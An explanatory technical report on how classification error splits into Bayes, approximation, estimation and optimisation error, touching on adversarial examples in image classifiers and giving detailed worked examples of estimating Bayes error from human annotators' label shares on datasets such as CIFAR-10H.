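# Bayes error and estimation error in classification, and which of them adversarial robustness methods can reduce

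## The three parts of a classifier's error

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network learns such a rule from labelled examples, and the rule makes mistakes on new inputs. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable because the input does not always determine the label. For example, two people can look at the same blurred photograph and write down different animals. In statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how rules learned from samples perform on new cases, the rate of unavoidable mistakes is called the Bayes error. The rest of the error has two sources. The type of network may be too limited for the task (approximation error), and training may not produce the best network of that type (estimation error). Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace the division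 into approximation and estimation error to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s.

Adversarial robustness methods train or alter a network so that it keeps its answer when somebody makes a small, deliberate change to the input. A network has one error rate on ordinary inputs and another, usually much higher, on inputs that an attacker has altered. Each rate has its own lowest attainable value, and the standard definitions concern ordinary inputs. One argument is that robustness methods can reduce only estimation error, because training cannot remove ambiguity from the data. Whether this is true depends on which of the two error rates one divides into parts.

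### Risk and the Bayes classifier

Theorists treat each pair of an input $x$ and its label $y$, one of $K$ classes, as an independent random draw from a joint distribution $P(x, y)$. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Supervised Learning* stresses that the learner never has access to this distribution, and that the independence assumption is a simplification made to prove theorems. Because the distribution is over pairs, one input can occur with several labels, and $P(y=k \mid x)$ is the probability of label $k$ given input $x$.

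A classifier $f$ turns $x$ into a class $f(x)$. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss, which under this charge is simply the probability of a wrong output:

$$R(f) = P(f(x) \neq y) = E_x\big[\,1 - P(y = f(x) \mid x)\,\big].$$

The right-hand form gives away the best possible classifier. A rule may choose its output at each $x$ without regard to its outputs elsewhere, so one can make the bracket as small as possible at every $x$ separately, by choosing the most probable class there. That rule is the Bayes classifier, $f^*(x) = \arg\max_k P(y=k \mid x)$, and its risk is the Bayes error:

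$$R^* = E_x\big[\,1 - \max_k P(y=k \mid x)\,\big].$$

The Bayes error, $R^*$, is zero only when almost every input has one certain label. A classifier $f$ adds to this error wherever it predicts a class other than the most probable one. At such an input $x$, the added probability of error is $\max_k P(y=k \mid x) - P(y=f(x) \mid x)$, and its average over all inputs is the excess risk, $R(f) - R^*$.

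### Architecture, and the identity

For the purpose of counting errors, an architecture is a set of functions. Fix the layers of a network and the connections between them, let the weights $\theta$ range over all their permitted values, and collect every function that results: $F = \{f_\theta\}$. Call the lowest risk in this set $R_F$ (strictly an infimum, since possibly no setting of the weights attains it). For a trained network $\hat f$ in $F$,

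$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R_F}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R_F - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}.$$

The identity holds for every distribution and every loss function because it only subtracts two numbers and adds them back. Brown and Ali note that the split of the excess risk also holds for every loss function. Neither of the first two terms can be negative.

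The Bayes error depends only on the distribution. The approximation error depends on the distribution and the architecture, so it is the same for every network of that architecture, trained or untrained. Only the estimation error depends on the network's weights, and therefore on the training data, the training procedure and chance. The error rate on fresh test examples estimates $R(\hat f)$, the sum of the three, so ordinary testing does not measure any of them separately.

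### Four inputs and one threshold

In a small example, four equally likely inputs are arranged in a row, and there are two classes, 0 and 1. The architecture allows one threshold, which cuts the row in one place and gives one label to every input on its left and the other label to every input on its right. A cut beyond either end gives all four inputs the same label. This gives eight possible rules.

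| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Bayes classifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Best threshold rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Learned rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |

The Bayes classifier errs with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on the four inputs, an average of 0.125. Its outputs along the row are (1, 0, 1, 0), which switch three times, but the architecture's single threshold permits only one switch. The best rule the architecture can represent is (1, 1, 1, 0), which errs on input 2 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2 and has risk 0.275. Suppose training produced the rule (1, 0, 0, 0), with risk 0.325. Its risk is then the sum of 0.125 Bayes error, 0.15 approximation error and 0.05 estimation error.

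The learned rule agrees with the Bayes classifier on input 2, where the best threshold rule does not, but disagrees with it on input 3. This disagreement raises the learned rule's error rate by 0.8 on a quarter of the cases, or 0.2 overall. The identity divides the total error rate into parts, but the approximation error cannot be assigned to particular inputs. The learned rule's only avoidable mistake, on input 3, contributes to both the approximation error and the estimation error.

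Many discussions divide error into just two parts, Bayes error and "estimation error", where the second means everything above the Bayes error. In the example, estimation error in this sense is 0.2. Better training can remove 0.05 of it, and removing the other 0.15 requires changing the architecture, but the two-part division suggests that better training could remove all of it.

Dropping the middle term, the approximation error, does no harm when the architecture contains the Bayes classifier or something very near it. Large neural networks may meet this condition. Brown and Ali think very deep networks can likely fit any function, which would make their approximation error zero. The classical universal approximation theorems offer some support, since they show, as Neal (2019) summarises them in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, that approximation error goes to 0 as a network's width increases.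 But real networks have finite width. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a survey by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), quotes a known rate for a common type of network. When the target function has $s$ bounded derivatives and the input has $d$ dimensions, $n$ parameters suffice for an error of order $n^{-s/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $s = 1$ and the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour photograph, halving the guaranteed error takes $2^{3072}$ times as many parameters. This does not estimate an image classifier's approximation error, because the functions needed to classify photographs are surely much easier to approximate than the worst function in the class. The assumption that the middle term is negligible therefore rests on the success of large networks in practice, not on the theorems.

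Training can also reintroduce approximation error. When a method limits how large the weights may grow, or how sharply the output may change, it searches a smaller set of functions than the architecture offers. *Foundations of Supervised Learning* defines approximation error relative to this smaller set, so tightening the limit increases it. If $F$ is instead defined as the full set of functions the architecture offers, the same increase in error counts as estimation error. Either convention works if used consistently.

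### What moves each part

Bayes error changes only when the distribution changes, which in practice means a change in what the input records or in how the labels arise. If a poorer camera made inputs 1 and 2 look alike, the merged input would have label 1 with probability 0.55, and the Bayes error would rise from 0.125 to 0.275. A better camera would lower it. More training examples from the same distribution would not change it, and neither would a larger network.

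Approximation error falls, or at least cannot rise, when the architecture grows to include new functions and keeps the old ones. Estimation error is harder to pin down. Training has no access to the risk and works instead with the empirical risk $\hat R$, the average loss on the training examples. Let $\hat f$ be the function in $F$ with the lowest empirical risk and $f_F$ the one with the lowest true risk. Then

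$$R(\hat f) - R(f_F) = [R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)] + [\hat R(\hat f) - \hat R(f_F)] + [\hat R(f_F) - R(f_F)].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk. Each outer bracket is at most the largest discrepancy between risk and empirical risk anywhere in $F$, so the estimation error is at most twice that discrepancy. A function is more likely to fit the sample well by chance when $F$ is richer, and less likely when the sample is larger. For families with $d$ parameters that enter linearly, *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, gives a bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$ on the average estimation error from $n$ examples, so four times the data halves the bound.

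*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the usual conclusion that enlarging the set of networks lowers approximation error and raises estimation error. This is correct as a description of the bounds, but it predicts the behavior of neural networks poorly. Neal stresses that an upper bound which grows with the number of parameters does not show that large networks have high estimation error, and he cites experiments in which wider networks did better on test data than narrow ones. The number of parameters seems to be a poor measure of how rich the relevant set of functions is.

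Training with a substitute for the 0-1 loss can also add to estimation error. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot use it, and training minimises a smoother loss instead. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses calibrated substitutes, which means that as the excess substitute loss goes to zero, the excess 0-1 risk does too. This guarantee is about reaching the Bayes classifier. If the architecture cannot reach it, the network with the lowest substitute loss may not have the lowest risk the architecture allows, even with unlimited data. The difference in risk is part of estimation error as defined above.

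### Optimisation error

So far, estimation error has included every way a trained network can fall short of the best one in its architecture. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish two of these. The training sample may be misleading, so that even a perfect minimiser of the empirical risk, $f_n$, is worse than $f_F$. The algorithm may also stop before it finds $f_n$ and return some $\tilde f_n$ instead. They use "estimation error" only for the average of $R(f_n) - R(f_F)$ over training samples, and call the average of $R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)$ the "optimisation error". The two add up to the broader estimation error in the three-part identity.

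The four inputs can illustrate both. A training set with one example of each input has a 58 per cent chance of giving every example its more probable label: 1, 0, 1, 0. On that set, the best threshold rule (1, 1, 1, 0) and the rule (1, 0, 0, 0) each get one example wrong. All other threshold rules do worse, and the data give no reason to prefer either of these two. If training selects (1, 0, 0, 0), the shortfall of 0.05 is estimation error in the narrow sense, even though none of the labels was misleading.

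If a second example of input 3 is added, again with label 1, the better rule errs on one example in five and the worse rule on two in five. An algorithm that still returns (1, 0, 0, 0) has not minimised the empirical risk, so the same 0.05 is now optimisation error.

Definitions of optimisation error vary. Jiao and colleagues measure it on the training set, as the empirical risk of the returned network minus the lowest empirical risk in the class. In the five-example case this gives 0.2, whereas Bottou and Bousquet's definition, the difference in true risk, gives 0.05. The training-set version can never be negative, but the difference in true risk can. If the fifth example had been a second copy of input 2 with label 0, the empirical minimiser would have been (1, 0, 0, 0), and an algorithm that stopped at (1, 1, 1, 0) would have had a true risk 0.05 lower than the minimiser's. Practitioners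 who stop training early hope for a similar effect.

Bottou and Bousquet included the third term, optimisation error, to account for computing time. When examples are scarce and time is plentiful, one can optimise until this error is negligible. When time is the constraint, optimising more precisely leaves time for fewer examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one random example at a time, gave the best results "despite being the worst optimization" method of those they compared. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes the same trade-off, in which spending more time on each minimisation requires either a smaller sample, which may raise the estimation error, or a simpler family of functions, which may raise the approximation error.

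For deep networks trained with squared loss, Jentzen and Welti (2020), in *Overall error analysis for the training of deep neural networks*, proved a bound on the total error with one summand for each source. The first vanishes as the network grows deeper and wider, the second as the sample grows, and the third as the number of random restarts of training grows. The third vanishes extremely slowly. For a network with three layers of weights and a widest layer of 100 units, the number of restarts enters the bound with an exponent of about 1/61,000. Jentzen and Welti call their rates presumably far from optimal, and the bound does not measure how much error optimisation causes in practice.

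### Two neighbouring ideas

The bias-variance decomposition describes the average error when training is repeated on many different samples. For squared loss, the expected risk is the sum of noise, bias (how far the average prediction lies from the best one) and variance (how much individual predictions scatter around their average). Many authors treat this decomposition as identical to the split into approximation and estimation error because the two look so similar. Brown and Ali showed how the two are related for a broad family of losses that includes squared loss. Bias equals the approximation error plus part of the estimation error, and variance equals the rest of the estimation error plus the optimisation error.

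The part of the estimation error that goes into the bias can be negative, because an average of many networks may be a function that the architecture cannot represent. The usual decomposition fails for 0-1 loss, but Brown and Ali describe a substitute in which a majority vote replaces the average. Suppose that over many training sets an algorithm returned (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) equally often on the four inputs. Their majority vote is (1, 0, 1, 0), the Bayes classifier, which no single threshold can express. The bias in this sense is zero but the approximation error is still 0.15, so zero bias does not prove that the architecture is adequate.

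The gap between training and test error differs from estimation error. Neal defines a network's generalisation gap as its true risk minus its training error, so it compares one network's error on two sets of data, whereas estimation error compares two networks on the same distribution. On the training set of four examples above, the best threshold rule has a training error of 0.25 and a risk of 0.275, while the rule that always outputs 0 has a training error of 0.5 and a risk of 0.525. Both have a gap of 0.025, but the first has no estimation error and the second has 0.25. Terminology adds to the confusion, since *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) writes out the three-part identity using "generalization error" for what this report calls estimation error.

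### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

Risk measures error on inputs drawn from the data distribution, but an attacker can choose inputs deliberately. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible change to a test image, found by deliberate search, could alter a network's prediction at will, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Networks with a different number of layers or a different training set also misclassified many of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as small but intentionally worst-case, which distinguishes them from the random blur and grain of ordinary photographs.

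To make "small" exact, we fix a distance and a radius $r$. The perturbation ball of $x$ is the set of all inputs within that radius, $B_r(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le r\}$. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also measures closeness by the norm $\|x - x'\|$. An adversarial example is a point $x'$ in the ball of a correctly classified input $x$ that the classifier labels differently from $x$. This definition applies the label of $x$ to every point in the ball. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* justifies this by observing that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows, which is plausible for a small radius and plainly false for a large enough one.

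For images, the most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale that *Auto-ART* (2026) uses, lets each of the 3,072 values change by at most 8, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. The changed picture looks much the same to a person. If every value in the original is between 8 and 247, the ball contains $17^{3072}$ distinct pictures, or about $10^{3780}$, and the attacker needs only one that the network misclassifies.

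The robust risk is the probability that the classifier gives some point in the ball around a random input a label other than that input's own. It can be far larger than the ordinary risk of the same network. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared networks built to resist attacks of this radius on CIFAR-10. They classified 82 to 94 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, and 27 to 64 per cent after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, had searched the balls for adversarial examples. The second range may overstate their robustness, since a failed search does not prove that a ball contains no adversarial example.

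## Bayes error and disagreement among human labellers

Nobody knows the joint distribution behind a real collection of photographs, so nobody can compute its Bayes error from the formula. Many authors instead use how often people mislabel the photographs or disagree about them, which is much easier to measure but can be higher or lower than the Bayes error. Annotators may all give the same label to an ambiguous picture, and they may disagree about pictures that a good network almost always gets right. Clark and Clark (2019) nevertheless write, in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*, that human error approximately equals Bayes error for visual perception tasks.

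Every error rate in this section is for ordinary, unaltered inputs.

### Why annotators disagree

People may label the same picture differently because it is too blurred to tell a cat from a dog. The picture shows one or the other, so it has a correct label, but the pixels do not determine it. If 70 per cent of the pictures that look like this show cats, the best rule is to label them all "cat", which is wrong for the other 30 per cent. These errors are part of the Bayes error of the intended task.

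Labellers can also disagree about where one class ends and the next begins, even when the picture is clear. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, has separate classes for shirts and coats, and a sharper picture of a heavy buttoned garment would not settle which it is. Whether such disagreement is part of the Bayes error depends on how the task defines the correct label. If the correct label is whatever a randomly chosen shopper would say, the disagreement is part of the Bayes error. If it is the category in the shop's catalogue, shoppers who say something else are mistaken. If nobody has defined it, the intended task has no definite error rate. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, expect medical images to have a relatively high Bayes error because even medical technologists can disagree on the right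 label. That follows if the images are ambiguous or the aim is to predict a technologist's opinion, but not if a later test could show which technologist was right and the image already contained the evidence.

Finally, an annotator may misread the instructions or click the wrong button. Such mistakes are label noise in the strict sense, meaning recorded labels that differ from the label the task intends. They affect only the Bayes error of the recorded labels, and usually raise it, but can also lower it. For example, if annotators label every picture that is too blurred to decide as "cat", the Bayes error of the recorded labels on those pictures is zero, even though 30 per cent of the animals are dogs.

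### The effect of random flips

For one simple kind of mistake the effect on the Bayes error is exact. Take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that each intended label turns into the other with probability $p < 1/2$, regardless of the input and of the label. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the intended label of input $x$ is 1. The recorded label is 1 if the intended label was 1 and survived, or was 0 and flipped, so its probability is

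$$\eta' = (1-p)\,\eta + p\,(1-\eta) = p + (1-2p)\,\eta.$$

The probability of a recorded 0 has the same form, with $1-\eta$ in place of $\eta$. Because $1-2p$ is positive, the less probable class is still the less probable one after flipping, and so

$$\min(\eta', 1-\eta') = p + (1-2p)\min(\eta, 1-\eta).$$

With two classes, the Bayes error is the average of this minimum over all inputs. Averaging both sides gives

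$$R^*_{\text{recorded}} = p + (1-2p)\,R^*.$$

The row of four inputs in the previous section had a Bayes error of 0.125. If one label in ten flips, the probabilities of label 1 change from 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.82, 0.26, 0.82 and 0.18. The Bayes error of the recorded labels is then 0.2, which matches the formula ($0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.125$).

By the same algebra, any classifier $f$ has risk $p + (1-2p)R(f)$ on the recorded labels. A network that always gives the intended label therefore has 10 per cent error on a test set where 10 per cent of the labels are flipped. Differences in risk between networks shrink by the factor $1-2p$, but in expectation the networks keep the same order. Anyone who knows $p$ can recover the risk on the intended labels from the risk on the recorded ones.

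Real labelling mistakes are rarely this uniform, because people confuse shirts with coats far more often than with sandals. When the chance of a flip varies with the input, the average no longer depends on a single $p$, and the ranking of two networks can change. The problem is worst for inputs that most annotators label incorrectly. On these inputs, the Bayes classifier for the recorded labels repeats the annotators' mistake, and a network that has learned the intended class is penalised for predicting it.

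### How far the Bayes error is irreducible

Textbooks call the Bayes error irreducible, but better inputs or a different labelling procedure can change it.

Suppose every picture is perfectly clear and each annotator errs on 10 per cent of them, independently of the others. With one annotator per picture, the recorded labels have a Bayes error of 10 per cent. With three annotators and a majority vote, the recorded label is wrong only if at least two of them err, which has probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$. Five annotators would bring the error below 0.9 per cent. Adding annotators therefore removes most of the "irreducible" error without changing the pictures or improving any classifier.

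Majority voting can also make the Bayes error of the recorded labels misleading. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the blurred pictures show cats. If each annotator independently answers "cat" with probability 0.7, a majority of three records "cat" with probability 0.784, so the Bayes error of the recorded labels on these pictures falls from 30 per cent to 21.6 per cent. A classifier that always answers "cat" for these pictures is still wrong about the animal 30 per cent of the time.

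Reducing that 30 per cent requires better inputs. Clark and Clark measured how human error depends on resolution, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They shrank the digits to random sizes between 1 by 1 and 28 by 28 pixels, enlarged them on a screen, and collected 10,000 answers. The human error rate followed an S-shaped curve, and by their fitted formula people misread about 69 per cent of digits 6 pixels wide, 25 per cent at 8 pixels and 5 per cent at 10.

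The experiment also shows why human error is a poor substitute for Bayes error. At a width of one pixel, the fitted curve gives an error of 99.6 per cent, whereas guessing a digit at random is wrong only 90 per cent of the time. Participants could decline to answer, and Clark and Clark counted that as an error. Even when people do their best, their error rate is the risk of one particular classifier, so it is an upper bound on the Bayes error.

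### Estimates from inputs and single labels

The oldest estimates of the Bayes error need only one label per input, which is all that most data sets have. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart's *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (1967) analysed the rule that gives a new input the label of the closest training example. With a very large training sample, the closest example is so near that it has practically the same class probabilities as the new input. The two labels are then like independent tosses of the same biased coin, so they differ with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. In terms of the smaller probability $r = \min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, this is $2r(1-r)$.

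Since $r$ is at most one half, $2r(1-r)$ is at least $r$, so the rule's error $R_{NN}$ is at least the Bayes error. And since $2r(1-r)$ is a concave function of $r$, its average cannot exceed its value at the average of $r$, which is $R^*$. Hence

$$R^* \le R_{NN} \le 2R^*(1-R^*), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R_{NN}}}{2} \le R^* \le R_{NN}.$$

On the row of four inputs, the nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited data has an error of 0.215, so by the bounds the Bayes error must lie between 0.1225 and 0.215. Its true value is 0.125.

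These bounds are only guaranteed for an enormous sample. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests models on problems whose class probabilities are known exactly, applies the estimators to samples of 200 to 2,000 cases. It uses one half of each sample to classify the other, takes the error as an estimate of the upper bound, and converts that into an estimate of the lower bound. It also warns that the bounds concern the average error in the limit and are not confidence intervals for a finite sample. The lower bound is the more affected by a small sample. If too few examples pushed the measured error on the four-input problem up to 0.3, the conversion would give a "lower bound" of 0.184, well above the true Bayes error. The problem is worse for photographs, because in thousands of dimensions even the closest training image is usually far away.

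Later methods estimate the Bayes error itself. Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, count how many examples of each class lie within a fixed distance of each data point. The ratio of the two counts estimates how much denser one class is than the other at that point, and a formula turns these ratios into an estimate of the Bayes error. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value, assuming that both class densities are smooth and stay between two positive constants. If the classes share a domain, this assumption rules out a Bayes error of zero, because both classes can then occur at every point.

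Their convergence rate also slows as the dimension grows. Under the weakest smoothness assumption in common use, the guaranteed mean squared error of the basic estimator falls with sample size $N$ as $N^{-2/(1+d)}$ in $d$ dimensions. For a small colour photograph, which has 3,072 dimensions, ten times the data lowers the guaranteed error by about 0.15 per cent. Averaging over several distances restores the usual $1/N$ rate, but only if the densities have at least as many derivatives as there are dimensions.

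According to Ishida and colleagues, *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Ryan Theisen and co-authors, 2021) computes the Bayes error of generative models called normalizing flows. A flow uses a reversible function to turn random draws from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, into artificial pictures. Because the function is reversible, a picture and the draw it came from carry the same information about the class. The Bayes error of the artificial pictures therefore equals that of the simple distributions, which is much easier to compute. The result is exact for the generated pictures, but its accuracy for real photographs depends on how well the flow imitates them. An imitation can look convincing and still get the overlap between two classes wrong, because the overlap is a tiny part of the distribution.

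### Estimates from annotators' shares

If somebody supplied the class probabilities, none of this machinery would be necessary. Let $c_i$ be the probability of class 1 at input $i$, which is what an ideal soft label would record. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error of a two-class problem as

$$\hat R^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(c_i,\, 1-c_i).$$

This is the definition of the Bayes error with the average over the whole distribution replaced by an average over $n$ inputs. The estimator uses only the soft labels and requires neither a model nor the inputs, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence without storing any patient data. With exact soft labels, the estimate is correct on average, and with 10,000 of them it is within 0.68 percentage points of the true value with at least 95 per cent probability, regardless of the dimension of the inputs.

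Exact soft labels do not exist for photographs, so researchers substitute the share of annotators who chose each class. The most widely used dataset of this kind, CIFAR-10H (Peterson et al., 2019), has between 47 and 63 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ishida and colleagues made a counterpart, Fashion-MNIST-H, with about 67 labels for each of the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), like much recent work, recommends such repeated labels for estimating the Bayes error.

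Estimating Bayes error from the label shares of a finite group of annotators introduces a bias, even if every annotator answers with exactly the right probabilities. For an input with $c = 0.9$, three annotators split two to one with probability 0.27, in which case the smaller share is 1/3. Otherwise they agree and it is 0. The smaller share therefore averages 0.09 instead of 0.1. At $c = 0.5$ it averages 0.25 instead of 0.5, and with a single annotator it is always 0. The bias is never upward, because the minimum is a concave function, so random variation in the shares cannot raise its average.

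With about 50 annotators and 10,000 images, the bound that Ishida and colleagues proved on the bias is about 0.42, which is useless because a two-class Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) quote a looser form of that bound (0.557) and prove a much tighter one in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. With $m$ annotators, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ away from $c = 0.5$, and more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, only near $c = 0.5$. For CIFAR-10 regrouped into animals and everything else, they conclude that the bias is at most 0.00276.

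That last figure depends on an upper bound on the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues used 0.05 per cent, a network's error rate on the original CIFAR-10 labels. The shares come from different annotators working under different conditions, and their Bayes error is probably higher. If it were as high as 1 per cent, the same formula would allow a bias of about 1.4 percentage points.

The bias disappears if one also knows which class is truly more probable for each input. The estimate is then the average share of labels that went to the other class, and Ishida and colleagues proved that it is unbiased even with a single label per input. But knowing the more probable class for every input amounts to knowing the Bayes classifier's answers, so the estimate is just that classifier's measured error rate.

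On synthetic problems where the Bayes error was known, Ishida and colleagues found that the formula tended to underestimate it when they used a trained network's probabilities in place of annotators. They attribute this to overconfidence. If a network assigns 99 per cent probability to a label whose true probability is 90 per cent, the implied chance of error is 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

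### When shares are not class probabilities

Adding annotators corrects the sampling bias, but it does not help if their answers follow the wrong probabilities, as they do in CIFAR-10H. To build CIFAR-10, researchers searched the web for the name of each class, shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and had people remove those that did not fit. (Ushio and colleagues place the removal after the shrinking in their 2025 paper, but before it in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026).) The original label therefore began as a search term attached to a full-size picture. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken version and had to choose among ten classes. Their answers are less certain, which raises the Bayes error calculated with the formula.

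Ushio and colleagues propose using the original labels to correct the shares before applying the formula. Such a correction is called calibration. Probabilities are calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive a probability of 0.8 for class 1, 80 per cent belong to class 1, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. Suppose two equally common classes never overlap, so that the Bayes error is 0, and a procedure gives every input a probability of 0.5 for class 1. Half of the inputs belong to class 1, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 0.5.

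They therefore recommend isotonic calibration, which changes the values of the shares but keeps their order. Suppose the annotators' shares for five pictures are 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and the original labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The raw shares give an estimated Bayes error of 0.28. Isotonic calibration finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the labels in squared distance. The labels drop from 1 to 0 between the second and third pictures, so calibration replaces both labels with their average, 0.5. The calibrated shares are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which lower the estimate to 0.2.

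With many inputs, this estimate converges to the true Bayes error provided that the annotators' shares rank the inputs correctly. Annotators may be very underconfident or overconfident, as long as a picture that is more likely to show an animal also gets a higher share of "animal" answers. Random variation in the shares adds further error. The proven convergence rate is $n^{-1/3}$, which for 10,000 images is 0.046 times an unspecified constant. This is too coarse to guarantee the accuracy of an estimate that is only a fraction of a percentage point, so the support for using the method on such data comes from experiments.

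The ranking assumption can also fail. If most people mistake a frog for a stone but its original label is "frog", the frog is ranked at the wrong end, and no order-preserving correction can fix its position.

The uncorrected CIFAR-10H shares gave what Ushio and colleagues call a severe overestimate of the Bayes error, and every correction they tried lowered the estimate to a more reasonable level. On Fashion-MNIST, one of the corrections, which sorts the shares into 25 bins and averages the labels in each, still gave an estimate substantially above the test error of an ordinary network. A correct estimate can't be much higher than that test error, because any classifier's test error is an upper bound on the Bayes error, apart from sampling error.

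Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error of acceptance decisions at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They averaged each paper's review scores, weighted by the reviewers' stated confidence, and fitted a curve that turns the average into a probability of acceptance. The estimates range from 6.8 per cent for 2017 to 9.6 per cent for 2022. They measure how well the average score alone can predict the conference's decision, and calibration does not change that. A person who also read the reviews might predict the decision better. The estimates also don't measure whether the decision was right, so Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the exercise with 32,829 submissions, claim too much when they interpret the Bayes error here as the chance that an ideal reviewer wrongly rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one.

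### Testing an estimator without knowing the answer

The true Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, so estimates of it cannot be checked directly. The error rate of the best available network is an upper limit on the Bayes error, but an estimator that always returns the same small number would also stay below that limit. In 2021 Cedric Renggli and co-authors proposed FeeBee, which tests an estimator by adding artificial label noise to the data and checking whether the estimate rises by the right amount.

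In the two-class version, FeeBee replaces each label with a fair coin toss with probability $\nu$. Half of the tosses return the original label, so this amounts to flipping labels at rate $p = \nu/2$. By the flip formula, the new Bayes error is $\nu/2 + (1-\nu)R^*$. Nobody knows $R^*$, but it lies between 0 and $u$, so the new Bayes error must satisfy

$$\frac{\nu}{2} \;\le\; R^*_\nu \;\le\; \frac{\nu}{2} + (1-\nu)\,u.$$

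The score adds up how far the estimates fall outside this interval at many noise levels, so lower scores are better. With $u = 0.05$ and $\nu = 0.4$, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.23. An estimator that always returns 0.03 looks plausible on the original data but misses this interval by 0.17. An estimator that is always 0.04 too high also eventually falls outside the interval, because the interval narrows to nothing as $\nu$ approaches 1.

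| Correction applied to the shares | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SNLI | ICLR 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 0.00307 | 0.00240 | 0.00292 | 0.00013 |
| Platt scaling | 0.00278 | 0.00262 | 0.00305 | 0.00001 |
| 25 bins | 0.00253 | 0.00825 | 0.00356 | 0.00016 |
| Beta | 0.02396 | 0.08796 | 0.01392 | 0.00012 |

Ushio and colleagues (2025) tested four corrections to the shares of human labels. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling did well on every dataset, including SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Platt scaling and beta calibration both fit curves of a prescribed shape. Beta calibration did badly on the image data, and it had also done badly on synthetic data whose distortion had exactly the shape it assumes. Ushio and colleagues cannot yet explain why Platt scaling did well, because the label shares violate its assumptions.

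An accurate estimator gets a good FeeBee score, but an inaccurate one can too. Suppose an estimator tracks the artificial noise perfectly but starts from a wrong value $b$ between 0 and $u$. Its estimates are $\nu/2 + (1-\nu)b$, which lie inside the interval at every noise level, so it gets a perfect score. FeeBee therefore tests whether an estimator responds correctly to added noise, but not whether it has measured the ambiguity in the original data. Testing that still requires synthetic data with a known Bayes error, and *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) advises testing new estimators on such data over the whole range of possible Bayes errors.

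### Whether networks have reached the Bayes error

Ishida and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in four ways, such as animals against artefacts. They estimated the Bayes error of each split from the CIFAR-10H shares and compared it with the test errors of four networks. The best network, a large Vision Transformer trained first on other pictures and then adapted to CIFAR-10, had an error below the estimated Bayes error in all four cases. This is impossible if both numbers are right and refer to the same labels.

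They first suspected that the network had in effect been trained on test images. Some CIFAR-10 pictures appear, exactly or nearly, in both the training and test sets. The network's error rose slightly when these duplicates were removed from the test set, and rose much more on a newly collected test set. The network may therefore have overfitted somewhat to the old test set, but its error stayed below the estimate even on the new images.

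The mismatch between the two sets of labels was the better explanation. The network's test error measured disagreement with the original labels, while the estimate came from the answers of people looking at downsized images. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn at random in proportion to the CIFAR-10H annotators' answers, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. They concluded that the network had reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error of CIFAR-10H.

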